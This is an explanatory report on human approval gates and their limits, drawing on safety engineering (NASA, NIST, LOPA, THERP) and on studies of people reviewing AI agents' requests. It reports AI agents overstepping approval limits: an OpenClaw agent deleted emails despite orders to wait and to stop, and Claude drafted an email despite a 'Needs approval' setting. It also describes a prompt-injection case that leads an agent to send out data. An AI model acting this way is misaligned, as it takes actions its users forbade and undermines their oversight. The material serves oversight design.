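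NASA also requires prerequisite checks before a safety-critical command runs. Under its guidance, the software should prohibit the command until every condition holds, including valid sensor readings, a suitable environment and the operator's confirmation. The operator's approval alone is therefore not enough. If the chlorine sensor fails after the operator approves a dose but before the command runs, the gate should block the dose.

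Software must reject a command that arrives out of sequence if running it in that order could cause a hazard. Suppose the operator approves the 2 p.m. request at 3:05, after a new dose took effect at 3 p.m. The approval is genuine and matches the request, but acting on it would replace the newer dose with an older one. An expiry time or a rule that each new request cancels the previous one would prevent this.

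NASA's guidance suggests that the two independent actions an operator must take to override a software function should use distinct means of input, such as a touchscreen and a physical button, or separate windows or modes. Two clicks on "OK" in the same place would be a weaker safeguard, because an operator who did this every day would come to perform them as one movement.

A related NASA rule for crewed spacecraft, *HR-34*, requires the system to tolerate at least one inadvertent operator action without a catastrophe, even when something else has already failed. For critical commands, the guidance recommends that the operator first confirm the intention and the software then check that conditions allow the command. For example, the software would check that a backup is running before letting anyone switch off the main control system. This check can stop an operator who is confident but mistaken,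 if the designers foresaw the condition. NASA also wants the confirmation prompt to describe the command's effect, such as the loss of propulsion, which is more informative than asking "Are you sure?"

### Two actions and two people

One person can provide both inputs, even if they are well separated. An operator who mistakenly thinks 26 is the right dose will press both buttons, and so will one who means to do harm. If a second person is required, they may notice the mistake, and sabotage would succeed only if they joined in.

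NIST calls this "dual authorization", also known as two-person control (AC-3(2)). The system carries out a chosen command only after two authorised individuals approve it. NIST presents it mainly as protection against insiders and suggests rotating the duty so that the same pair don't have the chance to collude. A gate where software proposes a command and one operator approves it does not meet this definition, because the software isn't an authorised individual. To meet it, the plant would need two operators to approve an unusually large dose.

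A second approver also makes delay more likely. If each operator independently answers within the deadline 95% of the time, missed deadlines block 5% of requests with one approver and nearly 10% with two. The older text in Tenable's *AC 3(2)* did not require dual authorisation when public or environmental safety needed an immediate response. NIST's 2020 edition asks organisations only to consider the risk in such cases. That gives them more freedom, but it means the plant must work out whether two operators could both answer by 2:30.

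Separation of duties (AC-5) divides roles across an organisation, whereas dual authorisation applies to a single command. NIST requires the organisation to identify which duties to split between people, then set access rights to match. In NIST's example, security staff who administer access controls should not also administer audit functions. At the water plant, the engineer who sets the gate's dose limits should not be able to erase the record of changes to them. Otherwise one person could raise the limit, approve a dangerous dose and remove the evidence, even though every dose had passed through the gate.

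Both controls are used because two people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone, as the Missouri Office of Administration's *Separation of Duties* explains. An office too small to divide the roles must compensate, for example with more auditing and closer checks on its staff. A plant with one operator on the night shift could have a day manager review every approval the next morning. The review would come too late to prevent harm from a bad dose, but the operator would know that each approval would be checked.

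Software teams have long used similar rules for changes to code. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a check in which a policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of a project, and where the company's AI model, Claude, may approve. When several rules apply, the check uses the strictest. It reads the policy from the project's main version, so a proposed change cannot loosen the rules for its own approval. Letting Claude approve changes that it also wrote would satisfy the count in the policy, but would only weakly separate author from approver.

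### An instruction is not a gate

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, although she had told it to wait for her approval. According to her posts, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she had asked the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

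Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which an AI agent that has reached its limit on text replaces earlier material with a shorter version. Yue says her instruction was lost in the process. Screenshots in The Indian Express' *When AI agents misfire* show the agent announcing that it would trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue sent it several instant messages ordering it to stop, as Krebs on Security (2026) also reported, but the deletions continued. She had to run to the computer and kill the agent's processes.

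The agent announced its plan, but nothing made it wait for Yue's answer. It already had the access it needed to remove the emails, and the only barrier was a sentence in its own working text. Yan opens with this case and observes that an instruction in ordinary language is not necessarily an enforced boundary. The orders to stop had the same weakness, because they were also text for the agent to interpret.

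The cause is not entirely clear. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find and did not know whether she had missed one. When she later asked the agent whether it remembered her rule, it replied that it did and that it had violated the rule. This reply is weak evidence against the compaction explanation, since her question had just restated the rule. The cause hardly matters for the design of the gate, because an enforcement point outside the agent would have held the deletions whether the agent had lost the instruction, misread it or disregarded it.

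The agent then added a "hard rule" to its memory file, requiring it to show a plan and get explicit approval first. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but it works only if the agent follows it. OpenClaw's command approvals are a real gate because they block the command itself. They would have stopped these deletions only if the agent had reached the mailbox through such commands and Yue had required approval for them.

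### How much one approval should cover

A person can approve one action, a plan, everything in a session, or a standing rule that covers future actions. At the water plant, the choice would change both the number of decisions and what the operator knows when making them:

| One approval covers | At the water plant | Decisions a year | What the operator can't yet know |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | One hourly dose | 8,760 | Little, if the evidence is good |
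| A plan | The next day's 24 doses | 365 | How the water will change during the day |
| A session | Any dose in an eight-hour shift | 1,095 | Which doses the software will choose |
| A standing rule | Any change under 5% within fixed limits | One, plus exceptions | When the rule will apply, and to what |

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production AI agent systems as of April 2026. Fifteen ask for approval while the agent works, 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders, and 14 accept written policies. Wang and colleagues argue that requiring approval for each action gives a strong guarantee but tires users most, because a single programming task can produce dozens of prompts.

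To reduce the prompts, some products have a second AI model review actions. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer that they could barely see or control. In the Claude chatbot, they set a tool to "Needs approval", and Claude nevertheless created an email draft without asking. Its explanation was that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft is harmless, but an approval that the proposer can infer is not a separate approval. OpenAI's Codex had a visible switch for automatic review, off by default. (Wang and colleagues, by contrast, counted no production system that used a model to check actions against the user's intent. The products may have changed within weeks, or the two surveys may have drawn the category differently.)

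Approving a plan lets the reviewer see how the steps fit together, which could reveal a harmful combination of individually harmless actions. Agents often revise their plans as they work, so the enforcement point has to compare each action with the approved plan and refer any difference to the reviewer. Otherwise, the approval doesn't limit what the agent does. Plan approval is not one of Wang and colleagues' five categories, so their survey gives no count of the products that use it.

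A permission granted for one session should end with that session, but it may last longer than the user expects. Michael and Roesner found that once they had let Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, read or delete files in a folder, the app offered no way to withdraw the permission. New sessions started without it, but an old session reopened from the history still had it. They could remove it permanently only through the operating system, if the system allowed this, or by uninstalling the app. Of the 21 academic designs they reviewed, only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later.

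Standing rules approve actions before anyone has seen them. AWS accepts them for routine work if each rule covers a specific command, type of argument or resource, and if the organisation can audit and revoke it. It advises against rules that approve every future operation of a given type, because they remove human oversight of all those operations. Higher-risk operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or need fresh confirmation at intervals. Standing rules also need enforcement. Wang and colleagues point out that many products accept policies in ordinary language and leave the agent to interpret them, which they consider "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

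Yan tested whether standing rules protect people better. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, each supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. A third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and access to private information.

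People who wrote rules stopped the fewest excessive actions, about 40%, compared with 60% in the group that reviewed every action and 54% in the group with the model. Only the difference from the group that reviewed every action remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent writing them. The model had referred all seven excessive actions to people, so the experiment does not show how well users would do with an automatic reviewer that missed some.

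Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which sent the actions back to them one at a time, and they then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, and the other 15 ran under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked all 31 of the excessive actions they covered. Yan compared whole designs, so the study cannot show why people approved more after writing rules. Some later recruits also joined the rules group without random assignment. Still, the results suggest that a standing rule protects people mainly when it blocks an action outright. For the water plant, that would mean a fixed maximum dose that operators could not override, with individual approval for unusual doses below it.

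## How much risk reduction a human check can be credited with

An approval gate can work as designed and still let a harmful dose through, because the operator may approve it. Engineers have to estimate how often this will happen to decide what other safeguards a plant needs. Refineries, chemical plants and fuel depots estimate this with layer of protection analysis (LOPA), usually assuming that a trained operator will miss one dangerous condition in ten. Smith assumed far fewer failures, one in 1,000, for a check on military software.

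### How the analysis works

An analyst starts with an initiating event, such as a failed sensor, and estimates how many times a year it happens. The analyst then multiplies that frequency by the probability of failure on demand of each independent protection layer, which is the chance that the safeguard fails when the plant needs it:

Harm per year = initiating events per year × failure probability of layer 1 × failure probability of layer 2, and so on

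If an event happens once a year and two layers each fail one time in ten, harm should occur about once in 100 years. Many analysts also multiply by "conditional modifiers", such as the chance that spilled fuel ignites or that somebody is standing nearby. If the result is still above the tolerable frequency, the plant needs another safeguard. The analyst can convert the shortfall into a probability of failure on demand that an automatic safety system must achieve (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*).

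Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, describe the result as an order-of-magnitude estimate. The estimate is valid only if the layers fail independently. An analyst who counts two alarms that share a sensor as separate layers may make the plant look ten times safer than it is.

### Conditions for the tenfold credit

Analysts usually assign a human response a failure probability of 0.1, which cuts the risk tenfold. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, takes this to mean at least nine correct responses in ten, and notes that layer of protection analysis (LOPA) allows no better figure for a person. Even when training, procedures, workload and equipment are all in good order, Bridges and Clark put the failure probability at about 0.05, which analysts normally round up to 0.1.

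Ordinary working conditions can easily make an operator's error rate too high for any credit. Bridges starts from an error rate of 0.0008 for a task that somebody practises several times a day, then multiplies it by a factor for each condition that makes mistakes more likely. In a worked example, slight fatigue doubles the rate, the lack of a standard for spoken communication triples it, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by about 16. The result is 0.079, which is just low enough for credit. By the same method, shifts of 12 hours or more would raise the fatigue multiplier from 2 to 5 and the result to about 0.2, so the operator would get no credit.

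The person must also be independent of whatever went wrong. An operator who caused the problem can't be the safeguard against it, because the tiredness or misunderstanding that led to the mistake may persist. Bridges and Clark also exclude that operator's colleagues and supervisor, since people who work together come to trust one another. They normally allow an exception if enough time or distance separates the two actions, or if an alarm keeps repeating. At the water plant, an operator could be independent of a fault in the dosing software, but not of a wrong setting they entered that morning.

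Another condition for credit under LOPA is a clear signal, and approval gates fit this condition badly. Analysts mostly credit humans for responding to alarms, which indicate that something may be wrong. The water plant's operator sees 875 harmless proposals for every harmful one, all in the same format. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes how operators look for abnormal readings without an alarm. They are most likely to notice one on their first check, after which fatigue and the expectation that all is well soon make their chances low. An approver is in much the same position. The plant should therefore claim 0.1 only if something marks out suspicious proposals, such as a disagreement between two chlorine sensors, or if tests show that operators catch them without such a signal.

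Operators also need instructions and practice. For each alarm, Bridges recommends a troubleshooting guide that covers the immediate action, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Operators may not have time to read the guide in an emergency, so they have to practise until the response is automatic. This may take one drill per operator per alarm each year. Auditors should check the training and drill results, typically after one year and then every five years.

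Bridges accepts a failure probability of 0.1 on expert judgment alone only if the operator has at least 15 minutes and explicit instructions, can respond without help from others, and gets feedback on whether the response worked. Otherwise the plant must calculate or measure the probability.

### How much time the operator needs

Under Bridges's timing rule, the allowed response time should usually be no more than half the time available before harm. The allowed time should also be more than 10 minutes if the operator has to go out into the plant, or more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room. Within that time, the operator must notice the problem, decide what to do, do it and reach safety.

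A bad chlorine dose causes harm after 60 minutes, so the water plant can allow its operator at most 30 to notice and correct it. Suppose the software acts under supervision and a separate chlorine monitor sounds an alarm 10 minutes after a bad dose starts. Bridges allows 5 minutes for the decision in a simple process with an unambiguous alarm and a troubleshooting guide, and 10 minutes in a complex one. If correcting the dose takes another 5 minutes, the whole response takes 20 to 25 minutes and qualifies for credit. Without the alarm, an operator who checked the readings every four hours could take that long to notice the problem, and the plant could claim no credit. A plant also can't claim credit for an operator who has to diagnose an unfamiliar kind of fault.

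A harmful proposal has no effect while it waits at an approval gate, so delay matters mainly when the existing dose has become unsafe. In the earlier example, the supervisor's deadline of half an hour after the dirtier water arrived barely meets the rule, and only if changing the dose takes no extra time.

### Why a second checker adds less than expected

Two operators who each miss one harmful dose in ten will together miss one in 100 only if the second is as likely to catch a dose the first missed as any other harmful dose. Swain and Guttmann call such independence between a worker and a checker "most unusual".

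The technique for human error-rate prediction (THERP) adjusts error probabilities for dependence between two people. Let N be the probability that the second checker would miss an error when working independently. If the first checker has missed the error, THERP raises the second checker's probability of missing it from N towards 1. For high dependence, the increase is half the distance, giving (1 + N)/2. With N = 0.1, a highly dependent second checker misses 55% of the errors that got past the first.

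The table assumes that the first checker also misses one error in ten:

| Dependence | Second checker's failure probability | With N = 0.1 | Both fail | Combined reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 0.010 | 100 |
| Low | (1 + 19N)/20 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 69 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N)/7 | 0.23 | 0.023 | 44 |
| High | (1 + N)/2 | 0.55 | 0.055 | 18 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 10 |

Under high dependence, adding the second checker reduces missed errors by a factor of less than two. Better training barely changes this. Even if N fell to 0.01, the second checker would still miss about half of the errors the first had missed.

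Two checks are more dependent when they are close together in time and place, and when the people doing them have similar training, status and responsibilities. Swain and Guttmann illustrate the levels of dependence with somebody checking their own tax return. If the taxpayer adds up a column of figures again in the same way, the second check depends heavily on the first. Adding in the opposite direction lowers the dependence, and after a day's wait the check of the arithmetic is practically independent. But the taxpayer will probably misread an ambiguous instruction the same way however long they wait.

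At the water plant, two operators who sit together, read the same screen and know each other's answers are probably highly dependent. The plant could reduce this dependence by giving the second operator a different sensor reading and hiding the first operator's answer. It could also ask the second operator to estimate the right dose before seeing the software's proposal. If it is unclear which of two levels of dependence applies, Swain and Guttmann advise using the higher.

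Repeated checks by one person can be dependent too. Swain and Guttmann consider a technician who sets up test equipment wrongly one time in 100 and then uses it to calibrate three instruments. A faulty setup affects all three. Swain and Guttmann judged that nine technicians in ten would become suspicious when the second instrument also needed adjusting and that the tenth would carry on, so all three instruments would be wrong one time in 1,000. If the mistakes were independent, each with a chance of one in 100, all three would be wrong only one time in a million. An operator who starts a shift with a mistaken idea about the incoming water could similarly approve a whole series of bad doses.

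The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear power, has since developed another model of dependence. Analysts using it examine how one failed action changes the circumstances of later actions, so they need to know what links the failure to those actions.

### What companies claimed after Buncefield

In December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England and the vapour exploded. Companies with similar depots later used layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to assess their protection against overfilling and sent the results to the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 of these analyses, seven of them in detail, in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. They accepted the companies' descriptions as given, so the review is evidence about the quality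 of the analyses, not about how well operators performed.

In 11 of the 15 depot analyses, both main layers of protection depended on somebody responding to an alarm. In the other four, one of the layers was an automatic shut-off. Analysts usually gave the operator's response a failure probability of 0.1, which they copied from IEC 61511, the process industry's safety standard, without evidence from the site to support it.

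Many analysts also failed to show that the layers were independent. Alarms often shared a level gauge or a programmable controller. At one depot the same staff set up the fuel transfer, monitored it and responded to the alarms. The company still claimed the tenfold credit, arguing that an alarm gave the staff a second chance to notice their mistakes.

Some analysts multiplied the failure probabilities of human checks together and got very low risk estimates. To estimate how often a tank would have less room than expected, one company multiplied 14 ethanol deliveries a year by 0.001 for a measuring error by a third party and by another 0.001 for an operator failing to catch it. The result was one such event in about 71,000 years, before counting any protection layers. For a different mistake, the company gave a second operator's confirmation a failure probability of 0.01, a tenth of the usual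 figure for a person. Chambers and colleagues thought it reasonable to include that confirmation if it was truly independent, but concluded that the frequencies were too low.

Another company studied its own site with HEART, a method for estimating human error from the task and the working conditions. It put the chance of miscalculating the free space in a tank at 0.048 per delivery, or about nine errors in 192 deliveries a year. That is 48 times the figure that the first company took from the standard for a very similar task, though the sites differed and the reviewers suspected that this company's estimates were too cautious.

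The equipment that alerts an operator can fail as well. If an alarm and an operator each work nine times in ten, both work only 81% of the time, so the layer fails with probability 0.19 and cuts the risk by a factor of about five instead of ten. Chambers and colleagues considered 0.19 reasonable as a minimum. They suggested removing two other factors that a company had multiplied its risk by, 0.2 for staff training and 0.5 for fire alarms and emergency procedures. Training is better treated as a condition of the operator's credit, because a separate factor for it counts the same person twice.

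Only one of the 15 analyses tested how much its conclusions depended on its assumptions. When the reviewers put more realistic values into one analysis, the further risk reduction the depot needed rose from about 380-fold to 8,000-fold.

Most of the analysts still recommended better equipment. Eleven reports proposed a new or replacement safety system, usually one that would close the tank's inlet valve automatically, and the reviewers approved of these proposals.

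The Health and Safety Laboratory (2016), the regulator's research arm, later listed situations in which the regulator would refuse credit for an operator in LOPA. These include cases where the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor and alarm, operates equipment that belongs to another layer, or has other demands on their time. Applied strictly, the last condition would rule out many approvers, since people in control rooms usually have other work.

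### The sum for the water plant

The plant's safeguards together must cut the rate of harm from ten a year to 0.01, a factor of 1,000. If the operators meet every condition for the tenfold credit, the sum is:

| Human check | Reduction | Harm per year without other safeguards | Further reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| Two independent operators | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
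| Two highly dependent operators | 18 | 0.55 | 55 |

If approval by two highly dependent operators were the only safeguard, the plant would harm its customers about once every 22 months. Technical safeguards would have to stop 54 of every 55 bad doses that both operators approved.

A dose limit programmed into the ordinary control system would not be enough. Chambers and colleagues explain that, under IEC 61511, a control system not built to the standard can't be credited with a failure probability below 0.1, which is a tenfold risk reduction. One fuel depot estimated that its automatic shut-off would fail three times in 100, but that 33-fold reduction would also fall short. The water plant needs a more reliable safeguard that has its own sensor, is separate from the dosing software, and catches doses that are too low as well as too high.

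If a single operator depends on a monitor that fails one time in ten, their combined failure probability is 0.19, and the technical safeguards have to reduce risk by a factor of 190. Improving the software so that it makes fewer harmful proposals would lower the required factor proportionally. With two highly dependent operators and one harmful proposal a year instead of ten, the safeguards would need to supply a factor of only 5.5.

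### False precision and the case for drills

These numbers look more exact than they are. Swain and Guttmann had little data on errors in nuclear plants and made "no apology" for relying on their own judgment. They chose the levels of dependence partly because the results seemed believable. A figure such as 55 is subject to all of that uncertainty.

The choice of scale changes the result only modestly. An earlier formula of Swain and Guttmann's would give two highly dependent operators a combined reduction of 17.8 instead of 18.2. They also considered and rejected a scale that put high dependence three-quarters of the way to certain failure. On that scale the reduction would be 13, and the plant would need a further factor of 78 instead of 55. Two operators fall far short of 1,000 whichever of these scales is used.

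The miss rate for a single person matters more. In Yan's experiment with a simulated AI assistant, people who reviewed every action let through 40% of the excessive ones. They were not trained operators, but the same miss rate at the plant would reduce risk by a factor of only 2.5, and the plant would still need a further reduction by a factor of 400.

Practitioners reply that a plant can test its own figure. Bridges, who heads a process safety firm, describes drills at chemical sites in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm, then timed the response. Each drill took about 15 minutes, and every operator responded correctly within the time allowed. The American operators worked 12-hour shifts, so their success is some evidence that the fatigue multiplier can be too pessimistic.

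A site with 20 operators and 130 alarms has 2,600 operator-alarm combinations, and testing them all would take each operator about 22 hours a year. Bridges argues that if the responses are similar enough, the site could test a random sample of 131 instead, which would take about one hour per operator. If eight or more of the 131 drills failed, the site would lose the credit for all 2,600 combinations. Since real emergencies are more stressful than drills, Bridges recommends doubling the observed error rate, which lowers the limit to four failures.

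The drills did not test whether operators would notice a problem, because the card told them that an alarm had sounded. Noticing problems is most of an approver's job, so the water plant would do better to mix harmful test proposals in with the real ones, with the gate set to block them whatever the operator answered. If operators caught 29 in a row, the plant could be 95% confident that they missed fewer than one in ten under those conditions. Waiting for 29 real harmful proposals would take nearly three years. The test proposals would have to be rare, because operators who expected them would look harder than usual.

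Supporting a smaller failure probability takes many more tests. It would take 299 consecutive successes to show with the same confidence that operators missed fewer than one error in 100, and nearly 3,000 to justify the 0.001 that one fuel company used. A plant with two approvers could test them as a pair instead of guessing how dependent they are on each other. If at least one of them caught the error in each of 53 test proposals, that would support the combined failure probability of 0.055.

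## What experiments show about human reviewers

The tenfold credit assumes that a trained operator misses at most one dangerous condition in ten. In experiments, people reviewing AI agents' requests have missed far more. In one study that tested four review screens, reviewers approved about a quarter of the harmful requests even with the best screen. In a larger study, 86% of reviewers approved a single dangerous command hidden among routine ones.

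### Four approval screens

A request can look harmless even when it completes something the user has forbidden. Suppose a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. An attacker's instructions, hidden in a supplier's note, lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the earlier step that copied the rows into it.

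Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much a reviewer needs to see to catch requests that break a user's restrictions. Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, each reviewed 12 requests on one of four screens, for 960 decisions in all. Half the requests broke the restrictions, some openly and others only in combination with earlier steps.

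The plain screen described the action in a few words. The detailed screen added the exact values, such as the file and the recipient. The log screen added the user's original instructions and a list of everything the agent had done, in order. The summary screen contained the same facts as the log screen but combined the relevant ones to state the consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. Reviewers still had to judge whether the instructions allowed that.

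| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Risk reduction factor | Median time | Decisions an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.8 | 16.3 s | 221 |
| Detailed | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.3 | 23.4 s | 154 |
| Log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 3.1 | 38.6 s | 93 |
| Summary | 24.2% | 85.8% | 4.1 | 33.2 s | 108 |

The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the share of harmful requests that reviewers approved. The last column gives figures for a reviewer who works at the median speed without a break.

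Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. Organising those facts into a summary lowered harmful approvals by another 8 percentage points, but this gain may be due to chance. After allowing for differences between participants and between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate the reduction at 7.9 points, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. The summary made no difference when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests both with and without it.

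Reviewers with the summary also refused more harmless requests, 14.2% compared with 8.3% on the plain screen. These extra refusals matter more when harmful requests are rare. If the water plant's operators behaved like these volunteers, switching from the plain screen to the summary would stop about three more of the ten harmful doses a year. It would also block about 510 more of the 8,750 harmless ones, and each refusal would leave the old dose running. The plant would probably need to let operators ask for a second sensor reading instead of only approving or refusing.

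### Why the figures don't transfer to trained operators

A plant should not use either measured factor, 1.8 or 4.1, in its risk calculation. Half of the requests the volunteers saw were harmful, which gave them good reason to stay suspicious, whereas the water plant's operator sees one harmful request in 876. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, which suggests that both factors are too high.

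Other features of the study could make its figures too low. The volunteers had only two practice trials and lost nothing by making a mistake, while a plant's operators know their equipment and have trained on it. The analysis was also exploratory, with no plan registered in advance, and only 20 people used each screen, so another 20 might well have produced different rates. The case for showing reviewers more facts is easier to trust than the exact figures, because all four groups worked under the same conditions.

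Yan's experiment with standing rules had a somewhat more realistic mix of actions, with 7 excessive ones among 18. People with rules blocked fewer of the excessive actions than people who reviewed every action, mainly because they often approved the ones their rules referred back to them. When Yan repeated the analysis without the late recruits, the gap between the groups grew from 20 to 25 percentage points.

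Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Among the people who reviewed every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post about the user's travels. Many people would welcome the call. Excluding it lowers this group's approval rate for excessive actions from 40% to 32% and raises the risk reduction factor from 2.5 to 3.1, which is still far below ten.

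Participants reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked least. Asking reviewers how much in control they feel therefore doesn't show an organisation whether its approval gate works.

### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were probably harmless.

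Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through programming sessions in a test environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, and about 5% when it came after 50 or more prompts. Those rates correspond to risk reduction factors of 1.2 and 1.05, so the approval gate gave almost no protection late in a session.

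Anthropic had an interest in this result because it published the study to explain why an automated reviewer was replacing prompts as the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care. If less careful testers also tended to have longer sessions, fatigue would explain only part of the decline. Even so, the miss rate could be much lower than 86% and the reviewers would still fall well short of a tenfold credit.

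Programmers' reports of their own behaviour are only slightly more flattering. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. However, 76.6% said they check more carefully when a request involves writing, deleting or gaining higher privileges. People may therefore save their attention for requests that look dangerous, which doesn't help with dangerous requests that look harmless.

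*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files, 158 of which described confirmed harm. The way users reviewed requests was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the agent's actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without showing what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. People mostly post about things that went wrong, so these reports don't show how often review fails. They do make it plausible that poor prompts and missing review go together, since uninformative prompts give users little reason to keep reading.

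An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers out or show them innocent-looking summaries. It also reports more hopeful data from Anthropic, in which experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. They seem to be moving from approving each action to supervising the agent. That may be a sensible use of their time when they can undo the agent's work, but interrupting the agent after it has sent a payment doesn't reverse the payment.

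### How many decisions fit into an hour

At the median times in the table, a reviewer could make 221 decisions an hour with the plain screen and 108 with the summary. Yan's participants took about 142 seconds to make 18 everyday decisions, a rate of 456 an hour. All these rates are optimistic, because a few difficult requests can take much longer than the median and nobody reviews for an hour without pausing.

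A practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". That is 360 requests an hour, more than three times what a reviewer with the summary screen could handle. The reviewer would have to delay the agent, return to a screen with less information, or stop reading the requests. An organisation that wants the lower error rate therefore has to limit requests or pay for more reviewers.

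The water plant's operator, by contrast, has plenty of time, because only one proposal arrives each hour and judging it takes perhaps half a minute. The difficulty is staying alert through hundreds of harmless proposals in a row. The experiments provide little evidence about that, because they lasted minutes or at most a working session.

### Automation bias

Reviewers can also fail when they are rested, because they trust the software too much. This automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when an operator approves a dose of 26 because the software proposed it. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the software didn't flag it.

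Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, which is a failure to monitor automation closely enough. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not overcome it. Automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems to attention, so on their account a reviewer can look at the right number on the screen and still not take it in.

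If they are right, a sign telling operators to check carefully will achieve little, and adding a second operator will not necessarily help. Training can still help, because an operator who has never learned what a dangerous dose looks like can't recognise one however hard they concentrate.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they viewed AI favourably. Approval gates often create this difference in effort, because approving takes one click while refusing may mean writing a reason, finding the right dose and explaining the delay to a supervisor. A designer could reduce the difference by making both answers equally quick, or by asking for a reason either way.

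Time pressure is a less certain cause. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, cites conflicting results on time pressure and multitasking. It also describes a strict measure of automation bias, which counts only cases where someone first gave the right answer and then changed it to match wrong advice. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, measures how often participants agreed with the AI. That rate also rises when people accept good advice, so the two measures aren't comparable.

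*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared samples from the US Military Academy at West Point and the general public on an identification task. Participants answered first and then saw a recommendation. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. These rates are low compared with the miss rates for approval prompts, but the experiment covered only errors of commission. Participants also had an earlier answer to abandon, while a reviewer who approves a dangerous command without reading it usually does not.

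### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Legislators often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to oversee it. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that they can make matters worse. He cites evidence that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The policies still reassure officials and the public, he argues, so an agency can justify adopting a faulty or controversial algorithm by saying that someone will oversee it. When the algorithm then harms people, the agency and the vendor can blame the overseer for not catching the error.

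Experiments on risk scores, such as predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend, support his first step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which seeing a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened racial disparities. It also cites research on Kentucky judges, who adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations but later drifted back to their old habits. A rule that merely requires a human decision does not prevent people from following a bad score or ignoring the tool.

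Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence through a democratic process.

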